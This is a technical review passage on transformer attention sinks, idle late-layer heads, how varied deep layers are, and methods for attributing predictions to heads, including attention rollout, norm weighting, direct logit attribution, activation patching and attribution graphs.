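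Swapping a sink's value vectors between two prompts would directly test whether they store information from the prompt. The swap changes nothing for a BOS token, because its vectors are identical in both prompts. If swapping the vectors of a full stop or an image token changed the model's predictions, the change would come from prompt information stored in those vectors.

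## Do deeper layers compute less varied things?

Deeper layers are less varied than earlier ones by several common measures. Part of the difference comes from the sink, because a head that gives most of its attention to one token looks uniform however it distributes the rest. Layers in the second half of a model also tend to make smaller updates relative to the size of the residual stream, and later computation depends on them less. But they still have a large effect on the current prediction, and no study has shown that their active heads all do the same thing.

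### Four measures of diversity

The spread of attention within a head is its entropy. At position $i$ it is

$$H_i = -\sum_{j \le i} A_{i,j} \ln A_{i,j}$$

which is zero if the head attends to a single token and $\ln i$ if it attends equally to every token it can see. The rank of the attention matrix measures something else, namely whether different positions attend to different places.

In a text of 100 tokens, a head that always attends to the first token and a head that always attends to the current token both have an entropy of zero at every position. But the first head's attention matrix has rank 1, because all its rows are the same, while the second head's has rank 100.

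Entropy and rank both ignore the value vectors, so they don't show what a head writes. Researchers can learn more about that by comparing, for example, how much each head contributes or the directions of the vectors that successive layers add. They can also skip a layer and measure how much the outputs of later layers change. This shows whether later layers use the skipped layer's output, but two layers with equally large effects could be doing different things.

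### Near rank-one attention

The best-known evidence for low diversity in deep layers comes from Sanyal, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Collapses*. They defined a matrix's approximate rank as the smallest number $k$ of singular values that accounts for 90% of the total when squared:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i^2 \ge 0.9 \sum_{i=1}^{T} \sigma_i^2$$

For each layer, Sanyal and colleagues recorded the highest rank of any head's attention matrix, averaged over 100 texts of 100 tokens. They call a layer lazy if even this highest rank is near one. Lazy layers made up 3 of the last 12 layers in the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium and 22 of the last 24 in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. LLaMA-3 8B may have no entirely lazy layers, but about half of its 1,024 heads were near rank one.

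The paper's main text describes attention in lazy layers as nearly uniform averaging, but its appendices show that many of the attention matrices have most of their squared weight in a single column, and that in layer 30 of GPT-2 XL almost all attention goes to the first token. Near rank-one attention in these models is therefore largely a strong attention sink.

A sink can also give a head a low approximate rank even when the rest of its attention varies. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token and 0.2 to the token just before the current one. In a 100-token text, the first column holds 94% of the squared weight, so the head has an approximate rank of 1. Yet the remaining 0.2 goes to a different token at nearly every position. If the sink's value vector is close to zero and the others have norm 5, the head writes a vector of norm 1 that depends almost entirely on the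 preceding token.

Sanyal and colleagues argue that attention has no meaningful structure beyond the sink, because the other tokens receive nearly uniform attention. However, the GPT-2 Medium attention maps they show are averages over three unrelated texts, and averaging blurs any attention that depends on content. A better test would delete the sink's column from the attention matrix, rescale each row to sum to one, and compute the rank of the result.

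They also tested whether lazy layers contain anything useful. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 Small, copied four of its layers into a new four-layer model, and trained that model for 100,000 steps:

| Layers copied | Average rank | Validation loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (random start) | – | 3.25 |
| 1–4 | 8.40 | 3.22 |
| 5–8 | 9.48 | 3.19 |
| 9–12 (lazy) | 1.22 | 3.23 |

The clearest result is that the middle layers transferred best. The other differences were small. The lazy layers came within 0.01 of layers 1 to 4, which have a much higher rank, and were 0.02 better than the random start, though Sanyal and colleagues conclude that lazy layers transfer little more than random weights do. In larger GPT-2 models, which they trained for only 10,000 steps after copying, early layers had a much clearer advantage over lazy ones.

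The Inheritune training method starts a smaller model from a larger model's early layers and adds more layers if the result isn't good enough. On one dataset, a 16-layer model trained this way averaged 48.08% on five tests, compared with 47.74% for the full 24-layer GPT-2 Medium and 46.84% for a 16-layer model trained from scratch. This suggests that 24 layers weren't needed to reach that performance. The larger model's late layers may still have contributed, since the smaller model's layers could have learned to do the same work during its extra training.

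### Uneven use of heads

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* uses the term "head collapse" for a state in which a fixed subset of heads does most of the writing. The name comes from mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks and can end up overusing some of them. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* measures the imbalance within a layer by the coefficient of variation of its heads' average gate values $g_h$, where a gate is one minus the attention on the sink:

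$$\text{CV} = \frac{\text{std}(g_1, \dots, g_H)}{\text{mean}(g_1, \dots, g_H)}$$

The coefficient measures how evenly a layer uses its heads, not how varied their work is. If 4 of a layer's 32 heads have fully open gates and the rest are shut, the coefficient is 2.65, whether the four active heads do the same job or four unrelated ones. If all 32 gates are at 0.05, the coefficient is zero, although every head is nearly idle.

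The paper's proposed training penalty is the sum of the squared coefficients over all layers, multiplied by the number of heads and a constant. A model can lower it by giving more heads useful work or by spreading the same work across several heads, so a lower imbalance isn't evidence of greater variety. For models that are already trained, the method applies the penalty to all but the most active heads. This protects existing skills but assumes that the most active heads are the ones that matter.

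### Studies that remove whole layers

Some of the earliest evidence that deep layers are redundant came from removing them. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) measures the angle between the residual stream vectors that enter and leave each block of $n$ consecutive layers, removes the block with the smallest angle, and connects the layers on either side. A short period of further training, called healing, then repairs some of the damage. A simpler version removes the deepest layers except the last.

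Removing up to half of a model's layers in this way had little effect on its MMLU score but did affect its performance on mathematics. ShortGPT, by Men and colleagues, used the Block Influence score for the same purpose.

Removing layers and then healing the model shows that the remaining layers can learn to work without the removed ones, but not that the removed layers did the same thing as each other or as the remaining layers.

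More recent studies find that removing layers does more damage on tasks where a model has to write out its answer. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports how removing one layer at a time affects scores on GSM8K, a programming test and a summarising test. Removing some early layers in Qwen and some deeper layers in Llama made little difference, but removing certain other layers sharply lowered the mathematics or programming score. The location of these other layers varied between model families and tasks. If late layers were interchangeable copies of one mechanism, removing any one of them should do little harm.

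Changing how performance is measured can even reverse which layers appear most important. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) concludes that shallow layers matter most when performance is measured by the likelihood a model gives to the correct text, while middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning and for generating answers. A study that uses only likelihood scores could therefore make the deeper layers look dispensable.

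### Do later layers build on one another?

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) gives the most direct evidence that the two halves of a model work differently. The experiments mainly used Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems. The norm of each layer's addition, relative to that of the residual stream, dropped sharply around the middle of the model and rose again only in the last few layers. The drop was most pronounced in the attention blocks, as one would expect if many heads in the second half write little.

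They then skipped one layer $s$ at a time and measured the relative change in what each later layer $l$ added. If $\Delta_l$ is the layer's normal addition and $\bar\Delta_l$ is its addition after the skip, the change is

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_l - \bar\Delta_l \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert}$$

Taking the largest value over all positions and problems can reveal rare uses of a layer. Skipping a layer in the first half considerably changed what later layers added, while skipping one in the second half changed it much less. Skipping a second-half layer only at earlier positions had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers near the top.

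Nevertheless, the late layers were about as important as the early ones for the prediction at the current position. Csordás and colleagues conclude that late layers perform important but mostly independent computations, which refine the current prediction instead of producing intermediate results for later use. These computations could still differ from one another, since twenty layers could each correct a different kind of error without using the others' results.

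In another experiment, the researchers trained linear maps to predict the residual stream in each layer of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B from each layer of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Predictions were best between layers at the same relative depth, so the researchers suggest that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. This experiment compares models of different depths, not earlier and later layers within one model.

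The residual stream also contains everything that earlier layers wrote, so its state is easier to predict than the latest layer's addition. If a layer adds a new vector only 5% as long as the stream, ignoring that vector raises the relative error by at most about 0.05. Predicting each layer's addition would be a stricter test of whether the larger model does anything new.

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) repeated much of this analysis on Qwen 2.5 models. They defined the depth at which a model finishes its main computation in three ways. One is the point where layers switch from partly erasing the stream's existing content to reinforcing it, judged by the cosine between each addition and the stream.

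The other two use the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to an intermediate layer. They mark where the prediction's divergence from the final one falls below half its maximum, and where its five most likely tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 0.3. For the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, these points come at the following fractions of total depth:

| Model | Layers | Reinforcing begins | Divergence halves | Top tokens overlap |
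|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

By the first definition, the fraction of layers after the transition hardly changes with model size, so larger models have more of these layers. Hu and colleagues treat them as underused. But their number depends on the definition. In the 32B model, 27% of layers come after the transition by the first definition and 5% by the third. An overlap of 0.3 is also a low threshold, because most of the final top five tokens may still be missing. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit-lens measures are somewhat unstable.

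Both groups found that models did not use more layers for harder problems. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) partly disagree. They used family stories in which a model must combine 2 to 10 relationships, and restricted each answer to a single token. In the largest models they tested, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the correct answers to easier problems began to emerge several layers earlier than those to harder ones. Smaller models showed little difference.

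They also replaced single vectors in one story with the corresponding vectors from a version with a different relationship, to trace how information moved between tokens. Models generally used more layers to combine information when the chain of relationships was longer. The earlier studies could have missed this effect because they averaged over all the tokens in an answer, many of which may be easy to predict.

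Training may also affect how much depth a model uses. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics, later steps of a calculation used deeper layers. The effect was clearer when the models were not trained to predict the questions. Transformers therefore don't always have the weak link between depth and difficulty found in ordinary language models.

### Similar layers can still do useful work

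In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) propose that most middle layers act like an ensemble. Each layer makes roughly the same kind of correction with a different error, and the errors partly cancel when the corrections add up. In Pythia 410M, the first and last layers turned the residual stream by nearly 90 degrees, while most middle layers turned it by around 26 degrees for a typical token.

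The vectors of about 0.4% of tokens hardly changed direction in the middle layers, and the ones the researchers checked belonged to the first tokens of documents. A massive activation would have this effect, because it makes a vector so long that small additions hardly turn it. The other 99.6% kept changing at a fairly even rate, even though most heads in Pythia 410M attend to the first token from layer 5 onwards. Layers can therefore keep changing most tokens' vectors while most of their heads are idle. Most of this change probably comes from the feed-forward blocks, although active heads and leftover attention could contribute.

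The vectors added by neighbouring layers point in quite different directions, but the layers can still be similar if those vectors share a small common part. Suppose every layer adds the same vector of length 1 plus an unrelated error of length 3. The vectors added by any two layers then have a cosine of only 0.1. After 20 layers, the common part has grown to a length of 20 and the errors to about 13, so the shared correction outweighs the errors.

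An ensemble of this kind would still benefit from more layers. Liu and colleagues fitted losses from about 200 Chinchilla models, a family that Google DeepMind trained to study model size, and estimated that the part of the loss due to limited depth falls as $\ell^{-1.2 \pm 0.3}$ for $\ell$ layers. Doubling the number of layers would divide that part by between 1.9 and 2.8, whereas it would stay the same if the extra layers did nothing.

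However, an average angle cannot show that two layers do the same thing. Liu and colleagues compared the real models with small attention-free networks trained on artificial data. Their comparison supports the ensemble account for the average token, but a head that matters only after a rare trigger would barely change the average angle.

### How one token can make a layer look uniform

Another common measure of diversity is the matrix entropy of a layer's residual stream. The residual stream vectors of all the tokens form the rows of a matrix $X$ with singular values $\sigma_j$, and the entropy is

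$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

Low entropy means most of the matrix lies along a few directions. In many models, the entropy drops sharply in the middle layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that the first token alone can produce this drop, so it doesn't necessarily mean the tokens have become alike.

Let $x_0$ be the first token's vector, $M$ its squared length and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the other tokens' vectors. Let $\alpha$ be the share of $R$ that lies along the direction of $x_0$. The largest squared singular value is the maximum of $\lVert Xv \rVert^2$ over all vectors $v$ of length 1. Choosing $v$ in the direction of $x_0$ gives $M$ from the first token and $\alpha R$ from the others, so

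$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

The squared singular values sum to $M + R$. Writing $c$ for the ratio $M/R$, the share that belongs to the largest one is

$$p_1 \ge p = \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}$$

If $X$ has $r$ non-zero singular values, the entropy is highest when the remaining share is spread evenly over the other $r-1$. This gives the upper bound

$$H(X) \le -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) + (1-p)\ln(r-1)$$

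When the first token's vector is much longer than all the others together, $p$ approaches one and the entropy approaches zero, no matter how varied the other tokens are.

For example, take a first token of length 100 and 100 content tokens of length 1, all at right angles to it. Then $M$ is 10,000, $R$ is 100 and $c$ is 100, so the first singular value accounts for 99% of the total. The content tokens could all be at right angles to one another, which makes them as different as possible, or they could all be identical:

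| Content tokens | Entropy with the first token | Entropy without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| All at right angles | 0.10 | 4.61 |
| All identical | 0.06 | 0 |

The highest possible entropy with the first token included is 4.62, so both cases look almost completely collapsed. Removing the first token's row from the matrix shows that they are opposites. Comparisons of layers by matrix entropy should therefore exclude the first token and any other token with a massive activation.

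In real models, the first token accounts for much of the measured drop in entropy. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the bound nearly matched the measured entropy in the middle layers of Pythia 410M. In LLaMA3 8B, entropy normally fell to 0.02 bits, but it stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits when they removed the feed-forward output that creates the massive activation. Removing that output also changes attention in later layers, so a cleaner comparison would keep the model intact and exclude the first token from the entropy calculation.

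The rise in entropy near the end of the network can be equally misleading. The first token's vector is more than 1,000 times as long as a typical token's in the middle layers, but less than 10 times as long in the last layers. In a text with 1,000 other tokens, the ratio $c$ would fall from over 1,000 to less than 0.1. The bound would then barely limit the entropy, so the entropy could rise even if the content tokens became no more varied.

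Linear classifiers provide some evidence that the middle layers keep useful distinctions. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained a classifier on each layer's vectors, accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the model, where the entropy was low. This evidence is indirect, because the classifiers distinguished between texts, while the entropy compares tokens within one text. But it counts against the idea that low entropy means most information about content has disappeared.

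### What the last layers add

The same study contains some of the best evidence that layers near the end of the network do distinct work. When the researchers applied the logit lens to Wikipedia text, perplexity fell from more than 10,000 in early layers to between 10 and 25 at the output. In several models, the fall was steepest in the last 15% of layers, where some heads shift their attention to nearby tokens. Unlike sink heads, these heads attend to a different token at each position, and that token's value vector usually isn't close to zero.

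The logit lens probably exaggerates how much the last layers contribute. A middle layer may already contain the answer in a form that the final prediction step cannot decode, so part of the late improvement could come from converting the answer into a form it can. The tuned lens, which trains a separate conversion for each layer, would reduce this problem. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also didn't remove the local heads, so the timing alone does not show whether those heads or the feed-forward blocks improved the predictions.

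Curth and colleagues found that, in all their models, the logit lens gave family relations a high probability about two-thirds of the way through the network. That probability dipped in the final layers of almost every model, and the predictions became less concentrated. The researchers suggest that the last layers may correct overconfidence.

In Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy on the 10-step stories reached 50% in the middle layers but was only 10% at the output. The final layers can therefore make answers worse, although this model was trained on a different prompt format. A drop this large still shows that the final layers do more than repeat what the middle layers do.

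### One late mechanism or fewer active heads?

Dormant heads resemble one another because they all attend to the sink and write little to the residual stream. We can't infer from this what the active heads do. If a layer has 32 heads and only 4 are active on any one input, there are 35,960 possible sets of active heads, so the layer could still compute very different things on different inputs. The Llama-2-7B head that is dormant on prose and active on code shows that the active set can change with the text.

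The feed-forward blocks are another source of variety. Even if every attention head in a layer added nothing to the residual stream, the feed-forward block would still receive a different vector at each content token, and its output could differ for each one. The layer would not move information between positions, but it could still process the information already there. This fits the finding that late layers in Llama 3.1 70B matter for the current prediction but hardly affect later tokens.

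On current evidence, a high share of idle heads is better explained by fewer active heads than by a single uniform mechanism. The main reason for doubt is the ensemble account, which suggests that many layers make similar corrections on average. But that account describes whole layers, mostly in the middle of the network, and doesn't compare the heads within them.

A direct test would compare only active heads, at positions where the gate is open and the output is large relative to the residual stream. Researchers could measure how many directions these outputs occupy in each layer. They would need the same number of outputs from every layer, because a smaller sample would look less varied by chance. If the outputs of active heads occupied as many directions in late layers as in early ones, deeper layers would be using fewer heads at a time, but their computation would be no less varied.

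## How should a prediction be attributed when many late heads are idle?

Attributing a prediction means working out which words in the text, or which parts of the model, were responsible for it. When many late heads are idle, attention weights are misleading because most of the weight goes to a token that contributes almost nothing. It is better to measure each head's output at the position of the prediction, calculate how that output changes the predicted token's score, and check the result by altering the output and rerunning the model.

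### Averaged attention

The simplest method averages the attention weights of all heads and treats the tokens with the highest averages as the most important. Suppose that six of eight late heads put 0.9 of their attention on the BOS token and 0.1 elsewhere, while the other two put 0.05 on the BOS token and 0.95 elsewhere. The BOS token's value vector has norm 0.1, and every other token's has norm 5. The totals are:

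| Heads | Weight on BOS | Weight elsewhere | Weight × norm, BOS | Weight × norm, elsewhere |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Six idle heads | 5.4 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 3.0 |
| Two active heads | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.01 | 9.5 |
| All eight | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.55 | 12.5 |

The BOS token gets 5.5 of the 8 units of attention, or about 69%. Multiplying by the norms reduces its share to 0.55 of 13.05, or about 4%.

A quick fix is to leave out the BOS token, but the result depends on whether the researcher does this before or after averaging the heads. If the researcher averages first, the two active heads supply 76% of the remaining weight. If the researcher drops the token first and rescales each head's other weights to sum to one, all eight heads count equally, so the active heads supply only 25%.

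With the BOS token out of the ranking, averaged attention can work well. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, compared ways of ranking input tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They replaced the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens with zeros and measured the probability of the correct next token. They then did the reverse, keeping only the top-ranked tokens. The score is the second result minus the first, summarised over different numbers of tokens, so higher is better. They ranked only content tokens on the factual test Known 1000, and only tokens within the passage or review on the other two tests:

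| Ranking method | Known 1000 | SQuAD (reading) | IMDb (film reviews) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Target propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The researchers' own method, target propagation, traces the predicted token's score backwards through the model. Average attention came close to it on SQuAD but not on the other tests.

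*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that averaged attention works well for some models and is very inaccurate for others. Its method learns how useful each head is for attribution and applies those weights to new examples. Because these weights are fixed, they can discount a head that is nearly always idle but can't adjust for one that is idle on prose and active on code.

### Attention rollout

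Attention rollout tries to follow information through all the layers. With $A^{(l)}$ as the average attention matrix of layer $l$ and the identity matrix $I$ standing for the residual connection, it multiplies

$$\hat{A} = (A^{(N)} + I)\cdots(A^{(2)} + I)(A^{(1)} + I)$$

The BOS token attends only to itself, so weight that reaches it never leaves. If every other position gives it a share $b$ of its attention in every layer, its share of the rollout is

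$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{b}{2}\right)^N$$

With the 69% from the example, this is 97% after eight layers and more than 99.999% after 32, so rollout makes the distortion much worse than a plain average does.

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, observed this result in real models. Different texts produced nearly the same rollout, with almost all the weight on a few unimportant tokens. They separated the product into terms by the number of attention steps in each path. Sinks were weakest in the one-step term and stronger in the two-step term. In the example, the BOS token's share would be 69% after one step, 90% after two and 97% after three. A 32-layer model has more paths with 16 steps than with any other number, so the full rollout consists mostly of paths that end at the sink.

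Liang and colleagues also trained an image classifier to recognise which text had produced an attention map, then tested it on maps from a model it had not seen. When that model was Qwen2-1.5B, the classifier identified the text 27.9% of the time from full rollouts and 76.5% from three-step maps. The shorter paths evidently keep more information about the text, but this does not show that they identify the cause of a prediction.

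Rollout scored below random on Known 1000 even with special tokens excluded from the ranking, so dropping the BOS token at the end does not fix it. The causal mask is a likely reason. It lets each attention step move weight only to the same position or an earlier one, so over many steps the weight drifts towards the start of the text.

### Weighting by what each token supplies

The correction that reduced the BOS token's share to 4% is older than the term "attention sink". Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that a head's output is a sum of vectors $\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)$, where

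$$f(x) = (x W^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

is the value vector after the output matrix. They proposed measuring the length $\lVert \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j) \rVert$ instead of the weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ alone.

They tested this on BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Separator tokens and punctuation had large attention weights but generally contributed little to the output. The more attention a separator token received, the shorter its transformed vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The short vectors offset much of the attention, which supports the view that heads attend to separators when there is no useful information to gather.

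Combining norm weighting with rollout helps less than one might expect. If the BOS token's share is 4.2% in each layer, the rollout formula still gives it 49% after 32 layers. This is partly because rollout weights the attention block and the residual connection equally, even in a layer whose heads write almost nothing. The calculation should instead compare the heads' outputs with the residual stream they are added to.

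Norms also don't measure direction. Two long vectors can cancel each other, and a long vector may have no effect on the predicted token. Several short vectors that point the same way can matter more than long vectors like these.

### Projecting onto the prediction

Direct logit attribution takes direction into account. A logit is the score that the model gives a possible next token before the final softmax. The model calculates logits from the residual stream, which is a sum of contributions, so each head's direct effect can be read off separately. For a predicted token $t$ and a rival $t'$, the direct contribution of head $h$ is

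$$c_h = \frac{(u_t - u_{t'})^\top (\gamma \odot a_h)}{\sigma}$$

where $a_h$ is the head's output after the output matrix, $u_t$ and $u_{t'}$ are the two tokens' rows in the matrix that produces the logits, $\gamma$ holds the learned multipliers of the final RMSNorm, and $\sigma$ is the size by which it divides the stream. Comparing two tokens removes anything that raises every logit equally, which would not change the probabilities.

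In the eight-head example, suppose that each active head writes a vector of norm 4.75 and each idle head writes one of norm 0.5 from its leftover attention. The small contributions from the BOS token can be ignored. Suppose also that the direction favouring the predicted token has length 1 after scaling, and that the heads have these cosines with it:

| Head | Norm | Cosine | Effect on the logit difference |
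|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First active head | 4.75 | 0.6 | +2.85 |
| Second active head | 4.75 | −0.4 | −1.90 |
| Six idle heads, each | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.25 |

Each of the six idle heads contributes little, but together they add 1.50, more than the net 0.95 from the active heads. A researcher who discarded all six because of their norms would miss most of the support for the prediction.

A head's direct contribution can also include a constant that has nothing to do with the text. Let $b_i$ be the head's weight on the BOS token at the position of the prediction, and $\bar b$ its average weight over many reference texts. The output is then

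$$o_i = \bar b\, v_{\text{BOS}} + (b_i - \bar b)\, v_{\text{BOS}} + \sum_{j \ge 2} a_{i,j} v_j$$

The first term is the same for every text, the second changes only in size, and the third carries the content that the head adds. If $\bar b$ is 0.9 and $b_i$ is 0.05, the second term cancels nearly all of the first, so the prediction may reflect the loss of the first term as well as the added content.

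Jantsch and colleagues note that direct logit attribution misses effects that pass through later layers, so it is less informative for early heads. It should suit late heads better, since later layers depend less on them, but some indirect effects remain, and only an intervention can measure those.

### Ablation and activation patching

Both common forms of ablation can make an idle head appear to have affected a single prediction when it did not. Zero-ablation removes any constant output that later layers may depend on, while mean-ablation keeps the constant but can add content that the head did not write on the current text. For example, a head might be dormant on the current text but write a vector of norm 4.75, always in the same direction, on half of the reference texts. Its average output then has a norm of about 2.4, and mean-ablation substitutes that average for an output that was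 close to zero.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines a faithful attribution as one that predicts the effects of a stated set of interventions, where training has prepared the model for the states those interventions create. Zeroing a head that already writes almost nothing barely changes the model's state, but zeroing one that writes a large constant may create a state that training didn't prepare the model for. In that case, even an accurate prediction of the damage may reveal little about how the model normally works.

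Activation patching stays closer to the model's normal operation. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the name of a city, and copies one component's output from the second run into the first. If a head attends equally to the BOS token in both runs, its BOS contribution cancels, so patching mostly measures the part of the head's output that differs between the prompts. The change in the prediction includes both the component's direct effect and its effects through later layers.

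The choice of prompts limits which heads patching can identify. If both prompts contain an apostrophe in the same place, a head triggered by apostrophes may write the same vector in both runs. Patching that head then changes nothing, even if it is essential to the prediction. A second pair of prompts, only one of which contains the apostrophe, would reveal its effect.

Patching every component is also slow, because each needs its own run of the model. Testing all the heads in Llama-3.1-8B one at a time takes 1,024 runs for one pair of prompts. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) builds a graph of the most important connections for any prediction from a single run, without prompt pairs. But in the comparison by Jantsch and colleagues, this method ranked input tokens worse than chance on Known 1000 (−4.27) and IMDb (−0.51). The graph is therefore better for choosing which components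 to patch than as a final answer.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs connect input words to a prediction through the model's individual neurons or its features, which are internal directions that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers usually calculate the connections from gradients while treating the attention weights as fixed. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds these graphs from feed-forward neurons, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and ignores input attribution to the BOS token in all its experiments.

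The BOS token could receive a large share of the attribution despite its short value vectors. Hundreds of sink heads can each add a little, and the inputs to late heads already include what earlier heads added from the BOS token. These small shares can accumulate across layers, as in the rollout calculation. Leaving out the BOS token is reasonable when comparing words, but the remaining shares no longer account for the neuron's whole activation.

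Another problem with fixing the attention weights is that the graph can show what a head carried but not why the head attended where it did. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) addresses this problem. In one example, a text mentions an Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The earlier graph had a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but it didn't explain why the model chose that name.

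Their method relies on an attention score's dependence on the product of a query and a key. If each residual stream vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from the attending position and one from the attended position. In the example, the relevant heads responded partly to features for names in general and partly to features for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys at "Sally", the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

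They also calculate how much each head contributes to a connection. For a source feature with activation $a_s$ and direction $v_s$, and a target feature with $a_t$ and $v_t$ in the next layer, the contribution of head $h$ is

$$a_s a_t \left(v_t^\top O_h V_h v_s\right) A^{(h)}_{t,s}$$

where $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the head's value and output matrices and $A^{(h)}_{t,s}$ is its attention from the target position to the source position. A head that gives nearly all its attention to the sink gets little credit for carrying information from a word, because the last factor is small.

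The main gap for idle heads is that softmax makes positions compete. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that explaining the score for one position does not explain why the head passed over the others. For an idle head, the winning position is usually the sink. If position $j$ holds a relevant word, the comparison that matters is

$$\ln \frac{A_{i,j}}{A_{i,1}} = s_{i,j} - s_{i,1}$$

A researcher could split both scores into features and subtract one from the other. The content of the BOS token's key is the same in every text, so the features at the attending position would largely explain why $s_{i,1}$ is high or low. This would explain why a head is inactive as well as why it is active. But it would cover only two positions at a time, so competition among many words would need a fuller analysis.

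The problem remained open in 2026. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for studying heads on a wide range of text and note that their analysis still examines one pair of positions at a time. This analysis would miss any rule of the form "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B". A head that attends to the BOS token by default follows this kind of rule.

Another approach is to retrain the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 with sparse attention, in which average attention to the BOS token falls to about zero from layer 5 onwards, whereas in the ordinary model it stays high throughout the later layers. After this training, fewer heads were also needed to explain 90% of the behaviour of both GPT-2 and OLMo on a copying task. However, the explanation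 applies to the retrained model, and the original may have produced the same prediction in another way.

### A procedure for one prediction

No single method handles both the sink and the indirect effects, so a careful attribution combines several:

1. **Keep the BOS token as it was in training.** Deleting it can remove the sink and change what most heads write. If the model had no BOS token in training, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* reports that a slightly weaker sink forms at the first token anyway. That token may be a real word, so leaving it out of the results could hide a real cause.
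2. **Measure each head's output on this text, after the output matrix and at the position of the prediction.** An average over the text is not a good substitute. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues selected about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B by average output norm and about 10% by output norm at the last token. Their overlap score of 0.58 means that about a quarter of the heads in each group were missing from the other.
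3. **Separate the constant from the content.** Run the model on a varied set of reference texts, record each head's usual weight on the BOS token, and split its output into the three terms given earlier. Look at the average of the content term as well, since it can contain a constant of its own.
4. **Project each part onto the difference between two logits.** Choose a plausible rival for the predicted token. Keep the signs, and add up the idle heads as a group before setting them aside.
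5. **Confirm the leading candidates by patching.** Use prompt pairs of the same length with the BOS token in both. Patch the idle heads together as well, because their joint effect may be visible when no single effect is.
6. **Check for compensation.** Repeat the patch while holding the attention weights of the other heads at their original values. If the effect grows, later heads were probably making up for part of the change.

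The last step can make a large difference. In the Aunt Sally example, Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3–10% of the heads to change the prediction. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They suggest that without this freezing, heads in later layers start attending to the name when earlier ones stop.

### Dormant on this input

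The procedure identifies heads that are dormant at one position in one text. Even within a task, a head can look idle at one position and essential at another. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined how models learn from examples to add one to every sum. Many of the heads responsible attended to the BOS token, but mostly at positions that had no causal role in the task. Averaging their attention over the whole prompt would make them look like ordinary sink heads.

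A head can also have several unrelated functions. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier research had linked to measuring line width in text. On a wider range of text, it also joined the pieces of long words and linked the two parts of years such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776". It attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. A test that used only years after 1986 would have missed this function.

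Another head was known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most strongly contained such a question. Luger and colleagues think it more generally repeats relevant content from earlier in the text. Calling a head "dormant" without naming the input therefore goes beyond what was measured, because it predicts the head's behavior on every text the model might process.

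### What a small set of active heads can show

Knowing which heads are active narrows the search for the cause of a prediction. If only 4 of the 32 heads in each of a model's last 16 layers write much at the relevant position, a researcher can begin by patching 64 heads instead of 512. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) obtained strong attributions from the attention of just one head when models copied an answer from a supplied passage. This is a favourable case because the answer is already in the text and the head only has to find it.

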